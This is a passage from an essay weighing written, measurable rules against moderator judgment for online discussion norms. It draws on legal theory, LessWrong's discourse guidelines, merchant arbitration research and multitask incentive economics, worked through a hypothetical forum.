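These figures are invented, but they show how Goodhart's law affects the calculation. The rule's error rate may start at 10 per cent and rise as members learn what they can get away with. At 15 per cent the rule needs 56 cases to break even, and at 24 per cent it never does. A supporter of rules would point to the table's last row, where the moderators make more errors than the rule. The moderators would have to measure both error rates to know which row describes their forum.

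The calculation also leaves out the time members spend working out what is allowed. Kaplow gives a good deal of weight to the burden on people subject to a law, because they are more likely to comply if they can easily find out what it requires. If a clear rule saves each of 200 members half an hour of wondering what the moderators will tolerate, it makes up for the 100 hours spent writing it before anyone files a complaint. But if the moderators have to rewrite the rule every year to close loopholes, they need 36 cases a year to justify the work, rather than 36 in total.

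In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. The common objection that rules are crude therefore doesn't apply to every rule, since a rule can be detailed, and officials can also apply standards crudely. The forum could exempt factual corrections of fewer than twenty words, which would spare the member who corrected the bus timetable. This would lower the rule's error rate, but the rule would take longer to write and be harder to learn. Comparing a one-line rule with a thoughtful moderator mixes up the choice of how much detail to include with the choice of when to decide it, and part of the rule's disadvantage may come from its brevity.

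### Following a rule where it fits badly

Kaplow's arithmetic leaves open what a moderator should do when they can see that the rule is about to produce an error. In *Playing by the Rules*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (1991) argues for following rules more strictly than many legal theorists would like, and for accepting that this will produce some bad results.

Schauer thinks of a rule as a generalization that people have agreed to be bound by. For example, a restaurant owner notices that dogs tend to disturb diners and puts up a sign forbidding them. The rule is over-inclusive because it excludes a quiet guide dog, and under-inclusive because it allows a shouting customer. In a review of Schauer's book, Judith Wagner DeCew gives the example of a minimum drinking age of 21, which is under-inclusive because some people over 21 can't drink responsibly. She explains that Schauer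 doesn't regard such rules as defective. They are rules because they are "entrenched", meaning that they control decisions even when a case conflicts with the reason for having them. An owner who admits every dog that seems quiet and removes every customer who seems loud is following the sign's purpose rather than the rule.

Enforcing a rule even where it clearly fails can reduce the total number of errors, because moderators who may make exceptions will sometimes make the wrong ones. Suppose the restatement rule gives the wrong answer in 10 of 100 cases. A moderator who is allowed to set it aside corrects 8 of those but also sets it aside in 12 of the 90 cases where it was right. There are now 14 errors instead of 10. If the moderator had wrongly set it aside only 5 times, there would be 7 errors, and allowing exceptions would have been better. The case for strictness therefore depends on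 how well the people applying a rule can recognize its exceptions, and it is strongest where they are inexperienced, rushed or biased.

Schauer also defends rules as a way to allocate power among decision-makers. If the forum's members vote for a restatement rule, they keep some control over moderators they can't watch. A moderator who thinks the rule gives the wrong result for the bus correction can still enforce it, because they accept that changing the rule is up to the members. Antonin Scalia, then a US Supreme Court justice, makes a similar argument about judges in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989). He concedes that every rule of law has "a few corners that do not quite fit", and that perfect justice would require freedom from general rules. He still prefers them, partly because a judge who announces one is also bound by it in later cases where they might dislike the outcome.

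Schauer allows officials to set a rule aside when the reasons for doing so are exceptionally strong. But a moderator seems to have to examine the whole case to know whether the reasons are strong enough, which is the work the rule was supposed to save. This problem doesn't defeat his approach. If a member left the box empty because they were warning others about a gas leak, a moderator can notice that without weighing how charitable the warning was. But the more often moderators look for exceptions, the less work the rule saves and the less members can rely on it.

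### Who benefits when norms stay unwritten

Leaving norms unwritten also gives power to particular people, as the American feminist organizer Jo Freeman argued in her early 1970s essay "The Tyranny of Structurelessness". Many women's liberation groups of the time avoided officers and formal procedures because they associated them with domination. Freeman replied that any group that lasts will develop a structure, and that refusing to make it formal only hides it.

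In her account, a few members are friends, so they talk between meetings, listen to one another more closely and arrive having half settled the questions the group is about to discuss. They need not be plotting anything. Other members sense that someone is making decisions but don't know how to take part, and they can't vote anyone out because officially nobody is in charge. Those who understand the informal rules have the least reason to write them down.

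On the planning forum, a newcomer who copied the regulars' jokes might get a cold reception without learning why. With a written rule, the newcomer has the same information as the founders and can cite the rule when a founder breaks it.

Freeman didn't expect formal rules to abolish friendships or informal influence, only to make it harder for a clique to run the group. She thought loose organization suited groups that met to talk about their experiences but failed when they wanted to carry out specific tasks. Her evidence was her own experience of the movement, so it shows how hidden rules can exclude people but not how often they do. The rules she wanted were mostly about who makes decisions, how members choose them, and how tasks and information get shared. Her argument supports writing norms down, but a group could follow all her advice without measuring anyone's behaviour.

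Written rules can exclude people too. If the forum's rulebook grows to forty pages, long-standing members will know which clause to cite and newcomers won't. Freeman's argument supports rules short enough for newcomers to read. Keeping rules short limits how many exceptions a group can add to make them fit better.

### Two attempts to write down how to argue

Members of LessWrong, who often call themselves rationalists because they try to reason more accurately, have tried several times to write down their norms. The most detailed list is Duncan Sabien's *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). Sabien argues that a culture of clear thinking doesn't arise by default and takes steady effort to maintain. LessWrong's members also come from many backgrounds and can't assume that others share their habits of speech, so hyperbole that friends would recognize may mislead a stranger.

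Sabien spent more than a year drafting norms based on principles, then gave up. Instead, he listed about a dozen people he considered unusually good at rational discussion, including Scott Garrabrant, who wrote the taxonomy of Goodhart effects, and wrote down what they seemed to do much more often than other people. This produced a "zeroth" guideline and ten more. Some are nearly checkable, while others depend on a person's state of mind.

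| Guideline, in brief | What another person can check |
|---|---|
| 0. Expect good discussion to take energy | Almost nothing |
| 1. Don't say straightforwardly false things | Whether a claim is false, if the facts are available |
| 2. Track and distinguish inferences from observations | Whether the writer separates them on the page |
| 3. Estimate and state your rough confidence | Whether a statement of confidence appears, and over many claims whether it was accurate |
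| 4. Make claims clear and falsifiable, or admit that you haven't | Whether anyone could name a result that would refute the claim |
| 5. Aim for convergence on truth, and treat others as doing the same | Very little, since it concerns motives |
| 6. Maintain at least two hypotheses | Whether the writer can give a second one when asked |
| 7. Be careful when interpreting or restating others | How the restatement compares with the original, though fairness needs judgment |
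| 8. Let people restate and retract | Whether someone keeps attacking a version that its writer has withdrawn |
| 9. Don't exploit ambiguous words or categories | Very little without judging what the words meant |
| 10. Apply the highest standard when assessing others' minds | Whether a comment makes such a claim, but not whether it took enough care |

Sabien didn't intend anyone to count violations. He describes the short versions of his guidelines as reminders for people who already understand the longer explanations, and warns that a novice may confidently misread them. He says that following the guidelines perfectly wouldn't guarantee good discussion and that breaking one is sometimes right, though anyone who does so should have a reason and be willing to discuss it. David Chalmers, in *Guidelines for respectful, constructive, and inclusive philosophical discussion*, takes a similar position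 on philosophy seminars. His specific norms serve the general ones in his title, but he doubts that the specific norms hold without exception and encourages groups to adapt them.

The guidelines are therefore written but mostly imprecise, and readers enforce them mainly through polite requests. For each of the ten numbered guidelines, Sabien suggests things a reader might say to a writer who has fallen short, such as asking what their next best theory would be if the first were false. A request like this makes an unobservable habit partly observable, because others can see whether the writer has an answer. It also takes much less work than a moderator's investigation. But it depends on the writer treating it as friendly, which Sabien asks people to do by default.

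Sabien says he was converting a description of good communicators into prescriptions, which risks causal Goodhart. Someone following the third guideline may add "about 80 per cent" to a claim without estimating anything. Sabien thinks the habits help, and predicts that an average member of the public who practised them for a month would think more clearly. This is plausible for some of the habits, since it is hard to name a second hypothesis without thinking of one, but he offers no test of the prediction.

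He did anticipate that people would use the wording against its purpose. The post includes an older pledge, which he and others had signed, to avoid tactics such as overstating claims or hiding behind ambiguity. Signatories explicitly didn't promise to tolerate "rules-lawyering" endlessly, which left them free to judge when someone was abusing the pledge.

Rob Bensinger, whom Sabien had listed as a good communicator, found that the guidelines didn't match his own idea of the basics, and offered ten principles in *Elements of Rationalist Discourse* (2023). They overlap with Sabien's on considering alternative hypotheses, stating uncertainty and separating what a person said from what a reader infers. Bensinger adds several others, such as making it acceptable to address one point in an argument without addressing the rest. He also includes "non-violence", which allows people to answer an argument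 with a counter-argument but never with threats, coercion or the publication of someone's private details. This is probably the easiest item on either list to turn into a measurable rule, because the prohibited acts are fairly distinct and nearly always harmful.

The most useful difference between the lists concerns honesty. Sabien's first guideline covers false statements, which a reader can often check. Bensinger asks people never to steer others towards less accurate beliefs, which also rules out misleading them with carefully selected true statements. His version is closer to the goal but harder to enforce, because someone has to judge intentions. It still doesn't match the goal exactly. A LessWrong reviewer objected that a teacher might reasonably move someone from a true but useless idea to a less accurate one that works better in practice.

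Bensinger named his principles with nouns such as "goodwill" and "purpose-minding" partly so that readers would consider them instead of obeying them. He also thought people would respond better to hearing that a comment fell short on a principle than to being given an order. Making a written norm feel less like a rule in this way gives up some of the clarity that supporters of measurable rules want from writing it down.

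Two people who knew the same community well, and who admired each other's way of arguing, wrote different lists. While the norms were unwritten, each could assume that others shared his version. Writing them down exposed the disagreement, which is useful even if nobody enforces either list. But newcomers may still be unable to use the lists. *Guidelines for productive discussions*, a third list that appeared on LessWrong a few months later, was meant for beginners. Its writer said that Sabien's guidelines probably wouldn't have made sense to them when they were new.

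### Who has the right to write the list

One commenter objected to Sabien's post on grounds of authority, comparing it to a sign that someone had put up in a shared garden without asking the others who used it. Regulars would know they could ignore the sign, but newcomers would assume they had to follow it. The commenter would have preferred Sabien to present the norms as his personal suggestions. Another reader later added that Sabien had blocked some people who disagreed with him about norms, so they couldn't argue against the list in the comments.

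Sabien replied that he had considered calling the post "Duncan's Basics" but decided that such a modest title would misrepresent his view. He believed the norms were much closer to an objective account of good discussion than to one user's taste. He also thought LessWrong had almost nothing to show beginners who asked how to take part, or to cite when members were frustrated with each other. He predicted that asking the community to draft a list would have given everyone a veto and produced nothing. He accepted that newcomers might think they should generally follow the guidelines, and considered that an improvement.

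Sabien was avoiding the kind of drafting effort Kaplow describes, which might have had no limit, and he was probably right that a single writer would finish sooner. But in his reply he mostly defended the content of the list, while the objection was about who had authorized it. Schauer's point that rules allocate power applies to whoever writes them, and Freeman would presumably have worried about an influential member setting expectations that others never agreed to. Bensinger avoided most of the problem with little effort by saying at the start that his list reflected his own view and that others might not accept it. LessWrong's moderators later had to decide whether the site should have an official list at all.

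### Judgment can be gamed too

Goodhart's law applies to moderators' judgment as well as to numbers, although the popular version suggests that only numbers invite gaming. When the forum relies on moderators, members adjust their behaviour to what the moderators will think of them. A moderator's impression is also a proxy for charity, and people can improve it without being more charitable. A member can build a good reputation through months of pleasant posts and then rely on it to get away with a vendetta. Someone who writes well can word an insult so politely that the angry reply looks like the offence. Others befriend a moderator, or complain first so that the moderator hears their side first.

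A standard that takes circumstances into account also rewards people for misrepresenting their circumstances. If moderators go easier on members who write in a second language or are short of time, any member can claim either, and moderators can seldom check. A rule that requires a restatement from everyone removes this incentive, though it also prevents moderators from making allowances for members who deserve them.

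Gaming a rule is also often easier to detect than favouritism. A moderator can search for restatements that copy the other person's first sentence, and anyone can compare a penalty with the wording of the rule. Favouritism leaves less evidence, because two cases that ended differently may really have been different. But a measurable rule doesn't remove favouritism if moderators still choose which breaches to pursue. The argument is strongest when the rule applies to everyone automatically, but then nobody is in a position to notice an absurd result. Moderators can also respond to a new trick as soon as they recognize it, while a rule has to be rewritten first.

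Several findings would count against the case for measurable rules. If the count of restatements rose after the rule took effect, but readers who didn't know which threads the rule applied to found the later ones no more charitable, the rule would be producing only compliance. If two moderators separately judged the same fifty complaints and nearly always agreed, and members thought the decisions fair, a rule would have little inconsistency to correct. Freeman's argument would be much weaker on this forum if newcomers who could read the rule still received more penalties than regulars who behaved the same way. Researchers have tested on Reddit whether posting rules changes how newcomers behave. And if members found a new loophole before each version of the rule had handled its 36 cases, the moderators would never recover the time they spent writing it.

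## The case for leaving norms to judgment

Even on a forum where nobody looked for loopholes, the restatement rule would sometimes lead to the wrong result. People write a rule with certain cases in mind, and members will eventually produce others. Defenders of judgment argue that someone has to look at those cases individually, and some add that enforcing a flexible norm can destroy the flexibility that made it useful.

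### Cases nobody foresaw

Aristotle made the first argument in the fourth century BC in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Laws have to speak in general terms, he wrote, but on some matters no general statement is correct. The lawgiver therefore writes down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in others. When it fails, someone should correct it as the lawgiver would have if present. Aristotle called this correction equity and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit each stone.

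He thought a law could need correction without being a bad law, because the difficulty lies in the variety of human affairs. His argument therefore supports letting a moderator excuse the correction about the bus, but not repealing the rule. It also requires the moderator to know what the lawgiver wanted. If 200 members voted for the restatement rule, some may have wanted fewer quarrels and others better arguments, and they might disagree about which exceptions to allow.

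The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a related difficulty in the meaning of words. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that a rule has a core of clear applications and a "penumbra" of uncertain ones. He later called this uncertainty open texture. In the penumbra, the wording can't settle the case, so a judge has to choose.

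Lecture notes from Pomona College give an example of how applying a ban on vehicles in a park mechanically can go badly. A judge might notice that all past cases involved self-propelled, four-wheeled things used on land, and so allow helicopters but ban large battery-powered toy cars. Hart replied to such examples partly by saying that critics exaggerate how much of the law is unclear.

Measurable rules also have borderline cases. The forum's limit of three empty boxes is exact, but someone has to decide which replies count as disagreements. "Has anyone costed this?" could be a sincere question or a sneer. The forum's program lets members mark whether their own replies are disagreements, which leaves the decision to the people with the most to gain from a particular answer.

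Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, thought that even Hart's clear cases depended on the rule's purpose. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is hard to believe that the rule was meant to exclude it. *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (Fuller, 1958) also discusses a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger whose train is late nods off upright at three in the morning, while a man with a blanket and pillow has settled down for the night but is still awake. Read literally, the rule prohibits only what the passenger is doing. Fuller concluded that a rule's language never decides a case by itself.

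The station example is awkward for supporters of measurable rules because anyone can observe whether a person is asleep. But Fuller's conclusion goes further than his examples support. They show that a clear rule can give a bad result, and readers can recognize the result as bad only because they already know what the wording requires. A park keeper doesn't need to think about the rule's purpose to turn away an ordinary family car. How much the memorial truck counts against the rule depends on how often such cases arise and how much harm the errors do, as in Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards.

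### What a short rule leaves out

Some written rules work better than others in unforeseen cases. In *Rules* (2022), the historian Lorraine Daston distinguishes thick rules from thin ones. A thick rule comes with examples, caveats and exceptions, and leaves people room to adapt it. One of her examples is the Rule of Saint Benedict, a sixth-century guide to monastic life, which sets a daily measure of wine for each monk but lets the superior grant more when the weather is hot or the work is heavy. A thin rule, such as the procedure for long division, is short enough and explicit enough that a person or a machine can follow it without interpretation. Thin rules work well when cases are alike and stay alike.

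The forum's restatement rule is thin. A thick version could present the rule with ten real replies, including the bus correction, and explain in a sentence why the moderators accepted or rejected each one. This version would be written and official, but nobody could use it to count violations automatically. People who dislike counted rules can therefore write a thick rule, in Daston's sense, instead of leaving a norm unwritten.

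The political scientist James C. Scott was more pessimistic about what administrators can write down. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he argued that states simplify local life to make it "legible", meaning that officials can count, tax and manage it from a distance. He began with German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species, which were easier to count and harvest. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did much worse, partly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and damaged the soil, neither of which they included in their timber accounts.

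Scott used the Greek word *metis* for practical knowledge that people gain through repeated experience in a particular place and can't fully turn into instructions. He found evidence of it in protests where people follow every rule exactly. Parisian taxi drivers, for example, sometimes put pressure on the authorities by obeying all the traffic regulations, which brings traffic to a halt. The regulations normally work because drivers know when to depart from them.

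Scott chose striking failures, many of them caused by powerful states, so his book can't show how often simplification does harm. The taxi drivers also kept their practical knowledge despite working under written regulations for years, and the trouble came from following them exactly. For the forum, this is a stronger objection to the program that locks accounts than to the guideline on the front page.

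### Grain merchants and their concessions

Disputes between merchants provide evidence about what happens when a third party enforces a flexible norm. Bernstein (1996), *Merchant law in a merchant court*, studied the National Grain and Feed Association, an American trade body that began arbitrating disputes between its members in 1896. Members must bring their disputes to its arbitrators, who are experts in the trade, and the association can expel anyone who ignores a ruling.

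American courts decide most disputes over sales of goods under the Uniform Commercial Code, whose drafters wanted the law to reflect the norms that merchants follow. Courts therefore consider trade custom and the parties' earlier dealings, and often let them override the written terms. Bernstein found that arbitrators from the grain trade were reluctant to do this, even though they know the trade's customs, and didn't let custom or past dealings change either the contract or the association's written trade rules.

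Her explanation is that merchants want different norms at different times. While they hope to keep trading, they follow "relationship-preserving" norms, such as making allowances when something goes wrong. Once the relationship is ending, a stage she calls an end-game, they may want a third party to apply the written terms.

Suppose a contract requires delivery by the first of the month, and the buyer twice accepts grain on the fourth without complaint. If a court can treat this as evidence that the contract allows three days' grace, the buyer has lost a right by being considerate. Next time, a careful buyer will insist on delivery by the first. Enforcing the flexible norm could make merchants less flexible. Aristotle described an equitable person as someone who takes less than their due even when the law is on their side. The buyer can safely do that only if they keep the legal right to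 delivery by the first.

Enforcement can also make good behaviour less informative. Bernstein (2001) noted in *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* that an intermediary who checks quality can tell whether a shipment met the contract, but not whether the seller fell short on purpose. Traders have to judge one another's honesty from experience.

In *Should the Law Ignore Commercial Norms?*, a comment on that study, Johnston (2001) gives the example of a cotton mill that could gain $100 by falsely complaining about a delivery. If arbitrators reliably catch such complaints, even a dishonest mill won't make them, so merchants can't tell from a mill's good behaviour whether it is honest. If arbitrators overlook small abuses, a mill that deals fairly gives up $100 it could have taken, and merchants learn that they can trust it. Readers of the forum likewise learned more about the people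 who wrote restatements while restatements were voluntary.

Johnston still wants legal penalties for the most serious abuses, because someone who is about to leave the trade has little reason to care about reputation, and refusing to deal with a cheat doesn't compensate the victim. Reputation also works against newcomers, who don't have one yet, and Johnston accepts that an accurately enforced duty of good faith could make traders more willing to deal with them. Freeman's objection to unwritten rules applies here too, since people with established reputations gain most when the group relies on reputation.

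Bernstein's evidence also supports strict written rules, at least for disputes. The merchants were flexible in what they asked of each other, but the arbitrators in their system applied written terms closely. On the forum, her theory would count most against the moderated standard, where moderators enforce "argue charitably" by judgment. It would support letting members overlook one another's lapses while moderators enforced a few plain rules.

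Charny (1996), in *Illusions of a Spontaneous Order*, replied that the trade rules are largely industry norms, and even define words such as "buy" and "deliver" by what the trade does. The association had chosen which norms to enforce, and large traders may have favoured the ones that suited them. Charny also doubted that a formal dispute always marks the end of a relationship. Unionized workers keep working while arbitrators consider their pay, and some dismissed workers return to their jobs after winning their cases. Suspended forum members are closer to these workers than to merchants in an end-game, because most of them come back and have to get along with the people who reported them.

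There is also less evidence than theory for the difference between arbitrators and courts. Johnston points out that one cotton tribunal mentioned custom only three times in its opinions between 1944 and 1991, but nobody had made a comparable count for courts. Bernstein herself cited 91 instances in which cotton arbitrators apparently tried to reach a fair compromise. According to Gillette (2004), defenders of the Code think she has shown at most that enforcing custom works worse under some conditions. Those conditions may include a trade in which expelled members lose their livelihood, whereas a person expelled from a forum can often open another account.

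### LessWrong considers an official list

In 2023, after Sabien and Bensinger had published their lists, some members of LessWrong wanted the site to adopt something similar. Ruby, a moderator, responded with *Should LW have an official list of norms?* and agreed that a list would help newcomers understand what the site expects, give moderators and users something to cite, and remind everyone to meet a higher standard. Ruby still thought declaring official norms was risky.

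The first risk was Goodhart's law. If members knew that moderators would judge their contributions against a list, some would write to satisfy the list and forget about finding the truth. Ruby quoted an essay by LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, which warns that someone who reaches the wrong answer can't excuse it by saying they behaved properly. But Ruby conceded that some Goodharting might be better than giving newcomers no concrete instruction.

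Ruby also expected rules-lawyering. One user would accuse another of attacking a straw man, a distorted version of an opponent's view, and the moderators would have to decide whether the accusation was true. Onlookers would join in, and the original subject would get less attention.

A list would also simplify what members knew about good discussion. The many people who vote on a comment each apply a more complicated sense of quality than anyone could write down, and that sense can improve over time. An official list would give more weight to the LessWrong team's wording and interpretation, and Ruby didn't believe the team's judgment was better than that of the members combined. Revising the list might also be hard, because people follow the norms they think others accept, and a second announcement may not reach everyone who remembers the first.

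Finally, Ruby argued that avoiding violations differs from seeking truth. People with new and interesting ideas sometimes break rules and say foolish things, and the surest way to avoid violations is to post nothing. Ruby preferred a list of practices "commonly considered good for truthseeking discourse", which newcomers could learn from without others calling them out for violations.

Several commenters shared these doubts. One said that the previous three months had shown talk of norms to be toxic, and that people should just downvote comments they disliked. Another feared that fixing the norms in a list would make them harder to improve, but acknowledged that "we have implicit norms anyway". Ruby made a similar point in a reply, saying that unwritten norms already influenced votes and moderators' decisions, so it seemed good to tell people what they were. Ruby added that a user who broke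 too many could expect a warning, then a limit on how often they could post, and eventually a ban.

One person Ruby consulted before posting was also wary of discussing norms but wanted moderators to set specific rules where possible, because without them moderators would find it harder to discourage bad behaviour consistently. This commenter accepted that some rules would have to refer to intentions, because the harm they address can't be described more simply. Another commenter distinguished official rules, which come from an identifiable authority, from the reactions of a crowd, which are less consistent and depend more on popularity and fame. This is a serious problem for Ruby's trust in the members' combined judgment, since a crowd may notice things a list of rules would miss but may also be more lenient towards popular members.

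Even without a list, moderation on LessWrong already depended partly on karma, a score that adds up votes. Moderators acted mostly against users who had been heavily downvoted or who they expected would be, and Ruby mentioned plans to limit automatically how often users with negative karma could post. Each vote involves some judgment, so karma is harder to satisfy mechanically than a checklist. But it becomes a target once a low score restricts posting, and members can raise it by pleasing readers instead of being right. Ruby offered the fears as considerations for discussion and gave no data on how common any of these problems were.

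### What the objections rule out

Few of these arguments count against all three of the changes that people call formalizing a norm.

| Objection | To writing it down | To making it precise | To attaching penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule foresees every case | No | Yes | Only if nobody can make exceptions |
| Rules omit practical knowledge | Partly, if newcomers learn only the text | Yes | Yes, if penalties force exact compliance |
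| Concessions harden into duties | No | No | Yes |
| People write to satisfy the list | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| People argue over what the wording covers | Slightly | Usually the reverse | Yes |
| A list goes out of date | Yes | Yes | Yes, since errors cost more |

People who fear rules-lawyering mostly fear having to enforce vague standards. Moderators argue about whether something was a straw man because deciding that takes judgment. They would have less to argue about if the rule only required members to quote the post they were answering, although members might then quote misleadingly.

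The best argument against any official text is that it will fall behind what the group has learned. A group with a working procedure for amendments can keep its text up to date. Bernstein counts 58 amendments to the grain association's Grain Rules between 1902 and 1996, about one every nineteen months, though many only clarified the wording (*The NGFA Arbitration System at Work*, 2007). The association also publicizes changes through its newsletter and website and runs seminars on the rules, which is more than most volunteer moderators could manage. One LessWrong commenter suggested something less demanding, a collection of posts that members considered the site at its best, with their reasons. This would be a thick rule that members could add to without rewriting anything.

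### Holding judgment to account

A group that relies on judgment still needs protection against favouritism. The grain association posts its arbitration decisions publicly, and arbitrators sometimes use them to point out a trade rule that needs changing, such as one that left "due diligence" too vague. Members must approve rule changes, and each firm has one vote, so the 600 small firms can outvote the 120 larger ones. Bernstein's account is very favourable to the association, which hosts it, but these procedures are easy to copy. The forum could publish a short explanation of every suspension and let members vote on changes to the guideline.

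Explaining a judgment takes time, and sometimes the person judging can't do it. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter suggested that people explain their votes, so that shared standards would develop from particular cases. Someone else replied with a link to a newcomer's first post, which seemed obviously bad but was hard to criticize briefly. They didn't want to spend thirty minutes working out why. A reaction like this may reflect the practical knowledge that Scott valued, or it may be prejudice, and the newcomer can't tell which.

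Moderators can at least test whether they agree. Suppose two of them separately judge the same 50 complaints and reach the same verdict on 34, or 68 per cent. If each upholds 80 per cent of complaints, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent by chance alone. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here *κ* is 0, so the moderators agree no more often than if they had ruled at random. If they agreed on 42 complaints, *κ* would be 0.5.

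Agreement doesn't show that the moderators are right, because both may favour the regulars. To check for this, the forum could remove the names from some complaints and compare the moderators' decisions on them with their decisions on similar complaints with the names visible. The forum would also have to be careful about rewarding moderators for a high *κ*, because they could raise it by relying on any cue they both notice, such as a swear word in a reply. They would then be applying a crude, measurable rule that nobody had written down.

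## The case for combining measured rules with discretion

The forum could count restatements without locking anyone's account, or use the count only to decide which replies a moderator should read. People who favour such mixtures think communities should ask how much to measure and what consequences to attach to each measure. Economists have mostly studied that question in workplaces, where employers can count only some of what workers do.

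### When a bonus draws effort from other work

Suppose the forum pays a moderator for 10 hours a week. The moderator spends *x* hours closing reports, which the forum can count, and *y* hours settling disputes, which it can't. The community needs both, so let its benefit be √(*xy*). Spending 5 hours on each gives a benefit of √25 = 5. Now the forum adds a bonus for closed reports, and the moderator moves to 8 hours on reports and 2 on disputes. The benefit falls to √16 = 4, even though the moderator spends 60 per cent more time on reports.

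The bonus might also persuade the moderator to work longer. With 12 hours split 9 and 3, the benefit is √27, or about 5.2, which is only 0.2 more than with no bonus. The two additional hours would have added 1 if the moderator had divided the 12 hours evenly. The bonus was worth paying only if two hours of the moderator's time were worth less than the 0.2 gain.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how large a bonus for measured work should be. In their model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus *α* for each unit of a measure with some random error. The worker puts more effort into the counted task until the bonus for doing a little more no longer makes up for the extra effort. The worker does only as much of the uncounted task as they would willingly do for nothing. If the two tasks compete for the same time and energy, doing more of the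 counted task makes the uncounted one more tiring, so the worker does less of it.

The employer chooses *α* to make the total benefit as large as possible, after subtracting the worker's effort and the worker's dislike of uncertain pay. The best bonus is

*α* = (*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *rσ*²*m*).

In the numerator, *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more effort on the counted and uncounted tasks, and *k* is how much uncounted effort the worker gives up for each additional unit of counted effort. The numerator is therefore the value of more counted work minus the value of the uncounted work it displaces. In the denominator, *r* is the worker's aversion to risk, *σ*² is the variance of the measurement error, and *m* is how quickly further counted effort becomes burdensome.

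The figures below are for the case where effort on either task is worth 1 per unit and *m* = 1 − *k*². In the last column, *rσ*² is 1.

| Uncounted effort lost per unit of counted effort (*k*) | Best bonus, exact count | Best bonus, noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (one task makes the other easier) | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
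| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The best bonus falls to zero as *k* approaches 1, even when the count is exact, so counting closed reports more accurately would not solve the forum's problem, which is that it can't measure the disputes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. In their example, a homeowner hires a builder to renovate a house and can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. The job is worthless without some attention to detail. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a fixed fee and has no preference about how to divide them between speed and detail, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible division. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on detail, so the builder stops paying attention to detail.

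This proof depends on the builder having no preference between the tasks. A moderator with no preference would respond to any bonus by spending every hour on reports, and the forum would get no benefit, since its benefit is also zero if either task gets no time. A moderator who spends 8 hours on reports and 2 on disputes must want to settle some disputes even without a bonus for it. The result is less worrying for groups whose members care about the uncounted work, because a small bonus then does limited damage.

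Some common contracts fit the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that home remodelling contracts rarely reward prompt completion, while commercial construction contracts often do, and they suggest that commercial buyers are better at specifying and checking quality. They acknowledge that another reason may be that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would nullify a deadline. They also compare fast-food franchisees, who pay at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties and keep the rest, with managers of very similar company-owned restaurants, who typically receive no explicit incentive. Franchisees also own the restaurant, so they have a reason not to neglect it to raise this month's sales. But companies choose their own contracts, so these comparisons can't show what would happen if a particular group added or removed a bonus.

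Reassigning tasks may work better than adjusting the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, and attach strong rewards only to the first. Suppose the forum has two moderators. If both receive the bonus and each works 9 hours on reports and 3 on disputes, the benefit is √(18 × 6), or about 10.4. If one works 12 hours on reports for a bonus and the other spends 10 hours on disputes for a fixed wage, the benefit is √(12 × 10), or about 11.0, from two fewer hours of work. The calculation omits a drawback of dividing the work, since a moderator who closes reports about an argument learns things that would help settle it.

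### Leaving checkable duties unwritten

Groups may also do well to leave some duties out of their rules, even duties they could check. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, argue that gaps in contracts are often part of a good design, though people usually attribute them to the cost of writing more or a failure to foresee what would happen. When nobody can verify some aspects of performance, it is often best to leave others unspecified, even ones a court could verify.

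Sanga (2017), in a paper also called *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, explains the idea with a contract between two parties. The first would do *a*, *b* and *c* in return for *x*, *y* and *z*, but a court can't tell whether the second has done *x*. If the contract includes everything a court can check, the first party has to do *a* even when the second skips *x*. If it leaves out *a*, the first party can choose to do *a* only when satisfied with *x*.

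Suppose trusted members of the forum can start threads without approval. The program can count a member's restatements but can't measure their patience with beginners. If the rules grant trusted status automatically after 100 restatements, a member who restates carefully but sneers at beginners will still get it. Giving moderators discretion to grant the status after 100 restatements lets them withhold it until the sneering stops.

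Combining measured rules with discretion works only under certain conditions. In a single exchange, according to Sanga, the parties have to act in turn, and *a* and *x* have to reinforce each other. In repeated dealings, deliberate vagueness helps if the parties care moderately about the future, because very patient people would cooperate without a contract and very impatient ones would abuse any discretion they had.

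Sanga tested the idea on executives' contracts at large American technology companies. Many such contracts include a noncompete, a promise not to work for or start a rival for a year or two after leaving. California treats these promises as void, but most other states enforce reasonable ones. Sanga therefore expected Californian employers to keep discretion over something else that the executive wanted. In California, 26 per cent of the contracts had a noncompete, compared with 85 per cent elsewhere. The Californian contracts that did have one almost always spread severance pay over the length of the noncompete, and the employer could stop paying if the executive joined a rival. Contracts in other states typically promised severance as an immediate lump sum, which the executive could enforce in court.

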